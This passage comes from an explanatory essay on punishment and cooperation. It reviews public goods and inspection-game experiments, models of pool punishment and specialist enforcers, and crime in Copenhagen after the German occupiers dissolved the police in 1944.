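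Recovering the cost of punishment is also harder in a large group. With 80 players and the same multiplier of 1.6, a lone punisher would have to spend more than 6.5 tokens to deter one free rider. That player's contributions would then return 0.4 tokens a round to each member, so the punisher would need 17 rounds to recover the cost.

When players are grouped with strangers after every round, a punisher still loses 5 tokens but gains nothing, because the benefit goes to whoever is grouped with the reformed free rider next. Selfish players would therefore never punish, and knowing this, they would have no reason to contribute.

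People who resent earning less than a free rider may punish anyway. But in Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness, even they have a reason to leave it to others. A contributor who spends one token moves 2 tokens closer to the free rider, but also falls 1 token behind each of the two contributors who spend nothing. The two effects on inequality cancel out, and the punisher is simply a token poorer. If the other two are punishing as well, the contributor has to spend the same amount just to avoid getting ahead of them. Spending the token is then worthwhile if

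$$\frac{2\alpha + 2\beta}{3} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha + \beta \ge 1.5.$$

Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 meets this condition. Punishing free riders then resembles a stag hunt, since people who care about fairness will punish only if others join them.

### Punishment in Zurich

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish free riders when they don't profit from it. They had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After seeing what each member had contributed, players could give each other up to ten punishment points, and each point took a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. A punisher paid 9 tokens to take half of a free rider's earnings and 30 to take all of them.

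Some students changed groups every round, while others stayed in the same group. Even in the groups that stayed together, the computer shuffled the order in which contributions appeared, so nobody could build a reputation. Players never learned who had punished them, and everybody knew which round was the last. If all the players had been selfish and had known this about each other, the chance to punish would have made no difference.

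| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as players could punish each other and fell as soon as they no longer could. The less a player gave compared with the rest of the group, the more the others punished them. In the lasting groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to take about two thirds of their earnings. When players in these groups kept some tokens and were fined for it, they gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

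Fehr and Gächter followed this in 2002 with an experiment in which no two players met twice. Cooperation was again high with punishment and broke down without it, and they attributed the punishment mainly to anger at free riders. Anger would also explain why people punish when doing so can't change anyone's behavior. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players paid to punish even though nobody would find out until the end of the session. The others kept contributing, perhaps because they correctly expected that somebody was punishing free riders.

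Free riders bear some of the cost too. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018), Weber, Weisel and Gächter sorted people into conditional cooperators and free riders, then had them play a single public goods game. The free riders contributed only when others could punish them, yet they spent about as much on punishing as the conditional cooperators did. This counts against the idea that strong reciprocity is a single disposition that makes people both return favours and punish cheats. Fehr and Schmidt's model can accommodate the result, because someone with a β of 0 and an α of 1.5 would keep every token in an ordinary game but still join others in punishing a person who earned more. A group that expelled its free riders might therefore lose some of its punishers.

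### When do the benefits exceed the costs?

Higher contributions don't make a group richer if its members spend the gains on fining each other. In Zurich, groups with punishment at first earned less than groups without it. Groups that stayed together earned more from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more by the last round. Among strangers, punishment raised earnings only in the last two rounds, by about 10 per cent at the end. Part of these relative gains arose because contributions kept falling in the groups without punishment.

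Whether a group gains from punishment depends on how long it stays together, because the losses come mostly at the start. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. In the short game, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. In the long game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. People who knew they would play 50 rounds gave more and punished less from the beginning. Earnings fell sharply in the last round, when punishing could no longer improve anyone's behaviour.

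Punishment can make a group more cooperative while leaving the punishers worse off. Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), had 104 people play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each round. Some could only cooperate or defect. Others could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner. This option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent in one version and from 43 to 60 per cent in another, where cooperating benefited the partner more. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version. People who punished more earned less, and in the first version none of the five highest earners ever punished.

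In pairs, the highest earners usually responded to a defection by defecting themselves, which hurts only the cheat. In a group of four, someone who stops contributing also hurts the other contributors. Groups need a way to single out the free rider, so the result for pairs doesn't show that groups would do better without punishment.

Retaliation could be a bigger problem for groups. In most of these experiments, players couldn't tell who had punished them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared the usual design with one in which players saw who had punished whom and could retaliate repeatedly, until everybody stopped or ran out of money. Ten groups of four played 30 rounds in each condition.

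| | Average contribution | Earnings per round, first half | Earnings per round, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Anonymous punishment | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Open punishment with retaliation | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Anonymous punishment eventually raised group earnings, as in the 50-round game. With open punishment, some players got into feuds, spending on punishment did not decline, and earnings never rose significantly above those of groups without punishment. Earnings under the two kinds of punishment did not differ significantly, and ten groups are too few to be sure that retaliation made the difference. Retaliation is still a plausible explanation, and most people who criticise a neighbour can't do so anonymously.

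### Punishing people who contribute

Some players punish those who gave as much as they did, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, call this antisocial punishment. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in fixed groups for ten rounds. Each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar extent in every city, but the amount of antisocial punishment varied greatly. There was hardly any in Boston, whereas in some cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

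| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. One would expect this if contributors lost as much to punishment as free riders did, since free riders would still earn 12 tokens more than contributors. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

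Revenge is one likely motive for punishing contributors. Students who had been punished more in one round punished fellow contributors more in the next, although they could only guess who had fined them. Some of this punishment may not have been hostile, however. Someone who gave 10 tokens and fined another person who gave 10 might have wanted both to give more.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the police and courts work less well. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that peer punishment works best alongside good formal institutions and does not simply replace them. Sixteen groups of students are too few to easily separate the effect of courts from that of other differences between the countries. Still, the results from Zurich and Boston clearly don't describe people in general.

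### An experiment with 360 conditions

These experiments differ in group size, length, price of punishment and much else, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for between 1 and 30 rounds. In some games, players could talk, see each other's earnings or reward each other. The researchers ran each combination of the other features both with and without punishment. The 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions.

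To compare such different games, the researchers scaled earnings so that 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the four-player game, average earnings of 20 tokens would score 0, 26 would score 0.5 and 32 would score 1. The first wave covered 320 conditions, with one game in each. The second tested 40 new conditions, chosen at random and registered in advance, with 8 to 12 games in each.

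| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions in both waves but on average made groups poorer. The loss in the second wave was smaller and could just about be due to chance.

A loss isn't surprising when people already contribute so much. In the four-player game, raising contributions from 73 to 80 per cent would increase each player's earnings by 0.84 tokens a round. If each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, the group loses four tokens for every one spent. Spending about 0.2 tokens each per round would therefore cancel the gain. The strangers in Zurich gave less than a fifth of their tokens without punishment, so they had much more to gain from it.

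The measured effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the first wave, the researchers grouped similar conditions to get more reliable estimates. Punishment lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster, a loss of 44 per cent, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in another, a gain of 43 per cent. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain. But the researchers estimate that real differences between conditions account for only about a third of this variation, and chance for the rest. The largest gains and losses are therefore probably exaggerated, though the effect of punishment clearly depends on the rules of the game.

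The researchers built a statistical model from the first wave and tested it on the second. For each of the 20 new sets of rules, the model predicted how well groups would do with punishment, based on the rules and how groups had done without it. It explained 53 per cent of the variation, compared with 2 per cent for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5 per cent for that of 500 laypeople. None of these 553 people individually did better than the model. The test was small, however, and the model's advantage over the academics' average forecast is barely distinguishable from chance.

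Communication was by far the best predictor. Scrambling the data on whether players could talk raised the model's prediction error by 60 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the next most important feature, whether the tokens started in the pot or in players' own accounts. Groups that can talk can agree on what counts as free riding and how severely to punish it, and they may need to punish less often. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Punishment eventually benefited groups in the 50-round game, but this result suggests that time alone may not be enough.

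However, the model predicted how well groups did with punishment, which is not quite the same as how much punishment helped them. It accounted for earnings without punishment, but only roughly, because in the first wave these came from a single group in each condition. Communication may look so important partly because it helps groups whether or not they can punish.

Knowing how much each coin spent on punishment took from its target hardly improved the predictions. This is surprising, because in the four-player game a lone punisher would have to spend more than 12 tokens to deter a free rider if each token removed only one, but just over 4 if each removed three. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than this ratio, or that their model picked up accidental patterns in the first wave. Perhaps people who punish out of anger don't calculate what it takes to deter someone.

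### How could punishers spread?

If punishers earn less than contributors who never punish, it is hard to see how a willingness to punish could have evolved. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson pointed out that punishing, unlike contributing, costs less as free riders become rare. Contributing always costs a player 12 tokens a round. A player who spends 5 tokens punishing each free rider earns 5 tokens a round less than contributors who don't punish if there is one free rider every round, but on average only 0.25 less if there is one every 20 rounds and 0.05 less if there is one every 100. Once punishers are common and free riders rare, even weak competition between groups may keep punishers from dying out.

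This explains how punishers survive but not how they become common. A lone contributor among three free riders earns 8 tokens and would have to spend more than 12 to deter all three. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) propose a model that solves this problem. People first signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. Each punisher's cost also falls as more people join in. For example, three contributors in the four-player game could deter a free rider for a little over 1.3 tokens each, and a free rider is less likely to fight back against three people than against one. Under these conditions, punishers can spread even when they are rare at first, and groups end up better off.

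Another solution is to let people opt out of the joint project. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which people can leave and live on what they produce alone. When nearly everyone free rides, the joint project produces nothing, so people do better by leaving. Contributors and punishers can then start to spread, because fewer free riders are left to exploit them. The model fits hunting parties better than irrigation canals, because a farmer can't easily opt out of the only water supply.

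In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) tested whether groups can learn to punish together. Groups of ten students played a public goods game in which each could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the total. A lone free rider earned 90 cents a round and everyone else 40. Each punisher added 10 cents to the free rider's fine, so it took four of them to make free riding no better than full cooperation. At the end, each group wrote advice, which the experimenter read aloud to the next group.

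When punishing was free, most members did it from early on. When it cost 1 cent, punishment in one series of groups died out by the fourth generation, then recovered until about five of the ten members punished in a typical round. Over the whole experiment, the price of punishing ranged from nothing to 5 cents and strongly affected how far coordinated punishment developed. Second-order free riding therefore remained a problem even when groups could discuss it. The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether punishment was necessary, because the students could also message each other every round, and contributions were high throughout when punishing was free.

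### Do people punish like this in everyday life?

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala questioned how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. He accepted that the experiments show a real willingness to punish, but found little evidence that costly punishment by individuals sustains cooperation in ordinary life. According to the ethnographic studies he reviewed, people in small societies mostly rely on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which require little sacrifice, or act as a group so that nobody takes much risk.

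Fehr and Gächter give an example from the British miners' strike of 1984. To isolate strike-breakers, mining communities expelled them from football teams and choirs, made them sing alone in chapel, and boycotted shops and cinemas. The punishment was severe, but it was probably a very small burden on each neighbour.

In *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied that disciplining defectors in societies without courts or police is essential to cooperation and often costly to those who do it. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cost. Both sides agree that people often punish together, which spreads the cost but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to speak first or fall out with a relative. Most laboratory games leave out this coordination by making players punish separately and without talking to each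 other.

In *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis describe a study in the main underground station in Athens. Actors dropped litter or blocked the walking side of the escalator in front of passengers they were unlikely to meet again. A minority of passengers objected, so costly punishment of strangers does happen outside the laboratory. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite the study as evidence that fear of retaliation is an important reason why people keep quiet.

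Balafoutas and Nikiforakis later ran field experiments with Bettina Rockenbach in which people could also withhold help from someone who had broken a norm. Many did so, and fewer people confronted the offender directly when they had this option. This supports Guala's view that people prefer to punish in ways that require little personal sacrifice when they can.

In the Zurich game, players punished most heavily those who had withheld the most. A fine has to increase with the amount withheld if it is to cancel the gain from free riding. In the field, however, people were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, and they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

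## How does a specialised enforcer change the incentives?

Members who hire a guard pay before anyone knows whether there will be an offence, whereas a member who confronts free riders personally bears a burden only when someone free rides.

Paying a guard in advance makes second-order free riders easier to find. While everybody contributes, people who would punish a free rider behave the same as people who would leave it to others. But the guard knows who has paid the fee, even if nobody ever offends.

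The drawback is that members pay for the guard even when there is nothing to punish. If a guard costs each of the four players 1 token a round, the group spends 4 tokens a round. In the earlier example, one act of peer punishment cost the group 20 tokens, so the guard is cheaper only if the players would otherwise punish more than once every five rounds.

### Will people pay for the police?

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this in Japan in 1986. Members of four-person groups could pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least to the public good. People paid, especially those who didn't trust others to cooperate, and contributions to the public good rose. Yamagishi later replicated the main results with 48 groups in North America. The Americans trusted each other more than the Japanese had and cooperated more when there was no fund. The two nationalities did not differ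 in how much they paid for the fund, although his theory had predicted that they would.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) modelled how such a fund could arise among people who copy those who earn more. In its main example, five people can each contribute 1 unit, which gives the other four a total of 3. If all contribute, each gains 2. Anyone can stay out and earn 1 alone. Before the game, players can pay a tax of 0.7, and every free rider then loses 0.7 for each person who paid.

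If the fund fined only people who failed to contribute, about one person in seven paid the tax in the long run. When it also fined contributors who hadn't paid the tax, practically everyone paid. But if nobody could stay out of the game, everyone ended up free riding.

Sigmund and colleagues also let taxpayers compete with people who punished free riders themselves. The taxpayers won only if the fund fined non-payers, and their victory made the population poorer. When all five contribute and pay the tax, each earns 1.3, compared with 1 if they worked alone and 2 if they could cooperate without the tax.

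Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski's *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) tested the model with groups of five. Contributing cost 50 cents, and so did a tax for what the researchers called the police. Offenders lost 1 euro for every player who paid the tax. In eight of the groups, players could also punish each other directly. Once the police began fining non-payers, most members of a group paid the tax in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

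These players could not get rid of the police. If the other four paid, a player who refused saved 50 cents but lost 4 euros. In separate groups that had only the police, fining non-payers reduced average income by about a third, to roughly 51 cents a round, compared with the 40 cents a player would have earned by staying out. Traulsen and colleagues made the tax expensive to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings. They also decided when the police would start fining non-payers, so the experiment doesn't show that a group would adopt that rule itself.

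It is uncertain whether every fund needs to punish people who don't pay into it. In models where people deal only with their neighbours, *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) found that those who paid could survive without this rule, but *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) found that they could not. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, suggest that a fund should pursue non-payers first, because it needs their money to punish anyone else. Starting a fund is harder still in a very large population. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, got one started in their model by first rewarding people who contributed.

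The model supports the incentive account because nobody in it cares about fairness or the group. But like the earlier model by Hauert and colleagues, it depends on people being able to opt out of the joint effort.

### The inspection game

So far we have assumed that the police punish every offender automatically. A real inspector has to decide whether to look, and a potential offender has to guess whether the inspector will. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

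Suppose an offender gains *g* but pays a larger fine *f* if the inspector looks. Looking costs the inspector *c*, and catching an offender brings the inspector a larger benefit *b*. If the inspector always looked, nobody would offend and looking would be a waste, but if the inspector never looked, everyone would offend and looking would be worthwhile. So in the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably.

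Let *q* be the chance of an inspection and *p* the chance of an offence. Offending earns $g - qf$ on average, and obeying earns nothing extra. Looking earns the inspector $pb - c$, and staying at home earns nothing. Each side is willing to mix its choices only if both options pay the same, so

$$q = \frac{g}{f} \quad\text{and}\quad p = \frac{c}{b}.$$

The size of the fine affects only how often the inspector checks. In the four-player game, a free rider gains 12 tokens. Suppose the fine is 48 tokens, which offenders can pay from savings, and that each inspection costs the inspector 3 tokens and catching an offender earns 15. The inspector then checks a quarter of the time, and people offend a fifth of the time. Doubling the fine halves inspections and leaves the rate of offending unchanged, because the inspector can check less often until offending is as tempting as before.

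| Arrangement | Inspection rate | Offending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 48, catch worth 15 | 25% | 20% |
| Fine of 96, catch worth 15 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Fine of 48, catch worth 30 | 25% | 10% |
| Fine of 48, inspector keeps half | 25% | 12.5% |
| Fine of 96, inspector keeps half | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The last two rows resemble the Swiss village of Törbel, where the official kept half of each fine. A bigger fine does reduce offending there, because it also gives the inspector more reason to look. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied an inspection game in which theory predicts that fines deter offenders, and the fines did deter them in the experiment.

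Guilt acts like a bigger fine in this model. If everyone felt guilt worth 8 tokens when they offended, the inspector would inspect only about 8 per cent of the time, and the offending rate would stay at 20 per cent. The result changes if most people would never offend. If only one person in ten is an opportunist and the inspector can't tell who they are, a random inspection brings in at most 1.5 tokens on average and costs 3, so the inspector doesn't inspect and the opportunists go unpunished. As in Frank's model of honesty, a minority of opportunists can survive because there are too few of them to be worth looking for.

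The equilibrium also assumes that the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate. If the inspector could, inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time would deter every selfish offender when the fine is 48. Doubling the fine would then let the group halve its spending on inspections without more offending. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term "leader" for an inspector who commits to an announced strategy.

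An inspector who lives on rewards for catches would not want to make this promise, because it means paying for inspections that catch nobody. The group has to hold the inspector to it, for example by checking a log of patrols. Commitment may not always be best for the enforcer. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares committing in advance with waiting to see how much people offend and then adjusting enforcement to match.

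### Do higher fines reduce offending?

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the prediction with 196 people. Rauhut and Junker (2009) give the detailed results in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Participants in Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The others could pay 5 points to inspect one person and earned 10 if that person had stolen. They played 15 rounds with a fine of 6 and 15 with a fine of 25, in either order. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

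| Fine | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Inspectors looked less often when the fine was higher, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. The higher fine therefore made theft less attractive, and people stole less. Rauhut and Junker reproduced these rates of inspection and theft fairly well with simulated players whose decisions were about half random, and they conclude that higher fines work because people are imperfectly rational.

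Randomness may not be the whole explanation. With the low fine, around a third of people did not steal even though theft paid on average, and some of them may have disliked stealing. Under the high fine, theft lost people money, so the fact that many still stole is better explained by mistakes or slow learning.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) instead changed the inspectors' reward, in an experiment with 200 people. A larger reward reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but it also led to more inspections, which the theory does not. People seem to respond to their own payoffs as well as to what they expect the other side to do.

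Enforcers may even try harder to detect offences when fines are higher. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran a single-round experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One person could take money meant for the Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detection, from 25 to 85 per cent, and in most versions paid the whole cost. Enforcers chose higher detection rates at higher fines when a participant had set the fine, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Perhaps they took a deliberately high fine as a sign that the offence mattered.

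Catching a thief earned the enforcer nothing, so the experiment did not test the inspection game's equilibrium. A selfish enforcer would always have chosen the cheapest detection rate, so the extra monitoring suggests social motives or a sense of duty. Potential thieves did not anticipate the extra monitoring. They saw the fine but not the detection rate, and on average they expected the same rate whatever the fine. Extra monitoring therefore deters people only if they know about it.

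### What keeps the enforcer working?

*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) compares specialist enforcement with community enforcement, in which people respond to an offence by withdrawing their own cooperation. The specialist enforcer is as selfish as everyone else but benefits from what the others produce. If the enforcer fails to punish an offender, everyone permanently stops cooperating.

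Suppose one of the four players becomes a guard and has no tokens to contribute. The other three contribute everything, and all four receive 24 tokens a round. If punishment works at the same three-to-one rate as before, the guard has to spend a little over 4 tokens to deter a free rider. A guard who doesn't punish loses 24 tokens in every later round, so the guard will punish if the next round matters at least about 0.14 times as much as this one, compared with 0.5 for the trigger strategy without a guard. A group too impatient to cooperate on its own may therefore cooperate under a guard, though each member gets 24 tokens instead of the 32 they would get if all four contributed.

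In this game, very patient players don't need a guard, because nobody can contribute more than 20 tokens. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let people contribute any amount and mainly consider groups that can't reach the ideal level. Let *V*(*x*) be what each other person gains when someone contributes *x*, and *H*(*y*) the harm an enforcer does to an offender by spending *y*. In a group of *k* + 1 people with a weight of δ on the next round, the largest contributions the group can sustain satisfy

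$$x = \delta k V(x) \ \text{ without an enforcer, and } \ x = H(y),\quad y = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,k V(x) \ \text{ with one.}$$

Without an enforcer, people weigh the cost of contributing in every round against the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. An enforcer weighs the cost of a single punishment against all those later benefits, so patience makes a much bigger difference. When δ is 0.9, the multiplier on *kV*(*x*) is 9 with an enforcer, instead of 0.9.

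Specialists therefore do better when people are patient, when the group is large or when the enforcer can do a lot of harm to offenders for each unit spent. If none of these conditions holds, the group is better off with everyone working. For example, four people with a δ of 0.5 are better off without an enforcer who does less than 0.2 units of harm for each unit spent.

The enforcer punishes only to preserve the benefits of cooperation. If neighbours also stopped cooperating after every offence, they would interrupt those benefits and give the enforcer less reason to act. When each unit of the enforcer's effort does at least one unit of harm to the offender, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish once and for everyone else to keep cooperating. A weaker enforcer needs help from the community, such as shunning the offender.

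Cooperation is also less fragile than under the trigger strategy, because it collapses only if someone slips and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each happens 5 per cent of the time, the chance of collapse is one in 400 per contribution instead of one in 20.

Threatening to stop cooperating altogether seems an extreme response to one lazy policeman. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a more realistic version in which senior officers discipline junior ones and the public's threat applies only to those at the top. In principle, the same threat can also discourage officials from robbing citizens, if people can see it happening.

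This extends the incentive account to the enforcers, but it still requires trust. Everyone has to expect others to keep cooperating as long as the enforcers do their job, and to stop cooperating if the enforcers don't. The model identifies the best such arrangement but doesn't explain how a group comes to expect it. A norm about what officials owe the public is one possible explanation.

### Who should do the punishing?

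Giving the job of punishing to one person also prevents members from waiting for each other to act. O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt (2009), in *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, tested this with 136 students in Kent. They played in groups of four that changed every round, first for six rounds without punishment. In the next six, everyone could punish in some groups, only one member could in others, and no one could in the rest. The computer picked the single punisher at random after the players had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

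| Compared with groups without punishment | One punisher | Everyone can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution per round | +5.5 tokens | +6.2 tokens |
| Profit per round | −5.5 tokens | −11.6 tokens |

One punisher raised contributions about as much as four did, at roughly half the loss. Profits in the groups without punishment were falling by about a token a round, so punishment might have paid off in a longer game.

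Single punishers also punished more often, on 57 per cent of their opportunities compared with 39 per cent when everyone could punish. They could not expect to profit from punishing, since they would probably meet different people in the next round. This favours the account based on social motives, although some may have punished because the researchers had given them the role. Drawing a new punisher every round limited the damage that any one selfish or lazy person could do. A permanent appointment would be riskier if even 10 to 15 per cent of people are consistent free riders.

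An enforcer's effect also depends on how the group chooses them. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives play a public goods game in which one monitor could punish the others. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and more still when they had elected that person.

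The incentive account explains why having a monitor helped, but not why elected monitors did better, since they had no greater power to punish. Their advantage fits the norms account, because an election can show people that others accept the monitor's authority. The farmers may also have elected people they already trusted, so the authority those monitors gained from being elected may not explain all of the difference.

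People may not choose enforcement at first, even when it would benefit them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds between a group where members could punish and reward each other and one where they could not. About a third chose the group with sanctions in the first round. By the end, more than 90 per cent had joined it and were contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

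The members did the punishing themselves, so this experiment is about choosing rules rather than hiring specialists. Higher earnings probably attracted many of the newcomers, as the incentive account predicts. Many people who had free ridden in the other group began contributing as soon as they moved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that opportunists are a fixed class who can never become useful members. A purely selfish newcomer would have contributed but left the punishing to others. Many newcomers also punished free riders, which suggests that they had adopted the group's norms along with its rules.

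## What happens to cooperation where policing is absent or withdrawn?

If people cooperate mainly because of incentives, most cooperation should stop when sanctions end, but if social motives or a trusted norm sustain it, much of it should continue. An occupying army once removed a city's police, which allows a test that no experimenter could run.

### Copenhagen without police

On 19 September 1944, the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police, which they saw as a potential military threat, according to the National Museum of Denmark. They deported about 2,000 officers, and most of the others went into hiding. Trolle (1945), who ran the Copenhagen state prosecutor's office, described what followed in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police").

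The city still had some enforcement. Courts and prisons stayed open, and an unarmed, untrained municipal watch patrolled the streets from late October. The watch began with about 30 people on duty and eventually had about 1,000 members. It arrested some 3,300 people, mostly caught in the act, but almost nobody investigated a crime once the offender had got away. Trolle's office received about 20,000 reports and replied to most of them, on a printed form, that it could do nothing.

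| Offence | What happened after the police disappeared |
|---|---|
| Robbery | About 100 reports in November, 206 in January and 219 in February, compared with 116 in all of 1943 |
| Theft | Daily insurance claims tripled at first, then fell to about double the 1943 level |
| False claims of lost ration coupons | All claims of lost coupons rose sixfold within about a month |
| Fraud and embezzlement | No apparent rise, apart from false insurance claims |
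| Murder without a political motive | No noticeable rise |
| Rape | Very few hospital admissions, but victims reported hardly any sexual offences |
| Traffic rules, shop hours and price limits | Most people kept them |

Trolle classed about 60 of the February robberies as political. That still left about 160 others, compared with a monthly average of about 10 robberies in 1943.

Trolle noticed that crime rose most where offenders could hope to stay unknown, as the incentive account predicts. A burglar's victim needs a detective to identify the thief, but an embezzler's victim usually knows who took the money and can sue. The evidence on fraud is weak, however, because Trolle's office turned away most fraud complaints and victims may have stopped making them.

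Judges gave much harsher sentences, but crime kept rising. Trolle concluded that a good chance of being caught deters people more than a heavy penalty. Yet in 1943 the police had solved only about 7,000 of 40,000 reported thefts, and 13 of just over 100 robberies. Either a small chance of arrest had deterred many people, or people had overestimated it.

Other things had changed besides the police. Robberies had already risen more than tenfold between 1939 and 1943, while the police were still at work. The war had spread weapons and poverty, and the Germans bought stolen goods and protected some criminals who worked for them. But Bak reports in *Forråelsen* that the Germans deported more than 400 people they considered "asocial" or habitual offenders, which may have reduced crime. She also warns that Denmark has no statistics on reported crime for 1944 and 1945.

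Robberies then fell to 161 in March and 96 in April, although the police were still gone. Lighter evenings and the underground policing that the resistance had begun may have helped. The absence of police can't explain all the changes from month to month. The jump in theft claims is harder to attribute to anything other than their absence because it came within days, though some of the claims were probably false.

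### A few criminals or many ordinary people?

Ration coupons are the best evidence that ordinary people took advantage of the lack of policing. Before September 1944, a family that lost its coupons got new ones but usually paid a fine about equal to their black-market price. Once nobody could collect fines, a family could sell its coupons, report them lost and get free replacements. The authorities eventually refused to replace coupons until the family had paid the fine.

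Trolle's office handled about 3,000 of these cases over the next six months, in a city of about a million people. Even if every claim was false, that is only about one for every 330 residents. The sixfold rise shows that the fines had restrained people who were not professional criminals, but it does not show that most people were ready to cheat.

Other people also responded to the lack of penalties. Some civil defence workers neglected their duties, and about 150 people stopped attending compulsory treatment for venereal disease. Young people left jobs that paid 80 kroner a week because they could earn more by buying cigarettes at 4 kroner a packet and selling them elsewhere at 6.

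Robbery may have been different, because a few dozen armed men could have committed most of the robberies, but nobody knows how many robbers there were. The earlier wartime rise in crime extended beyond the usual young male offenders. Bak describes research by the criminologist Karl O. Christiansen, which found that crime also rose among older men and that the number of female offenders tripled between 1938 and 1943. Part of the recorded increase may reflect stricter enforcement and more reporting by the public.

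Meanwhile, most people followed everyday rules. Passers-by stopped those who broke traffic rules, and few people wanted a reputation for exploiting the situation. This supports the norms account, but hostility to the occupiers may have made Danes unusually willing to keep order among themselves, so a city that lost its police in peacetime might not keep order as well.

### Police strikes and police numbers

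Montreal is the usual example of a city that did much worse. On 7 October 1969 its police and firefighters went on strike. Time's *City Without Cops* reports that the morning shift went to a meeting at 8 a.m. and the first bank robbery had happened by 11:20. Shops began to close by noon. In the evening, taxi drivers angry that they could not serve the airport led a crowd of several hundred against the garage of the company that was able to serve it.

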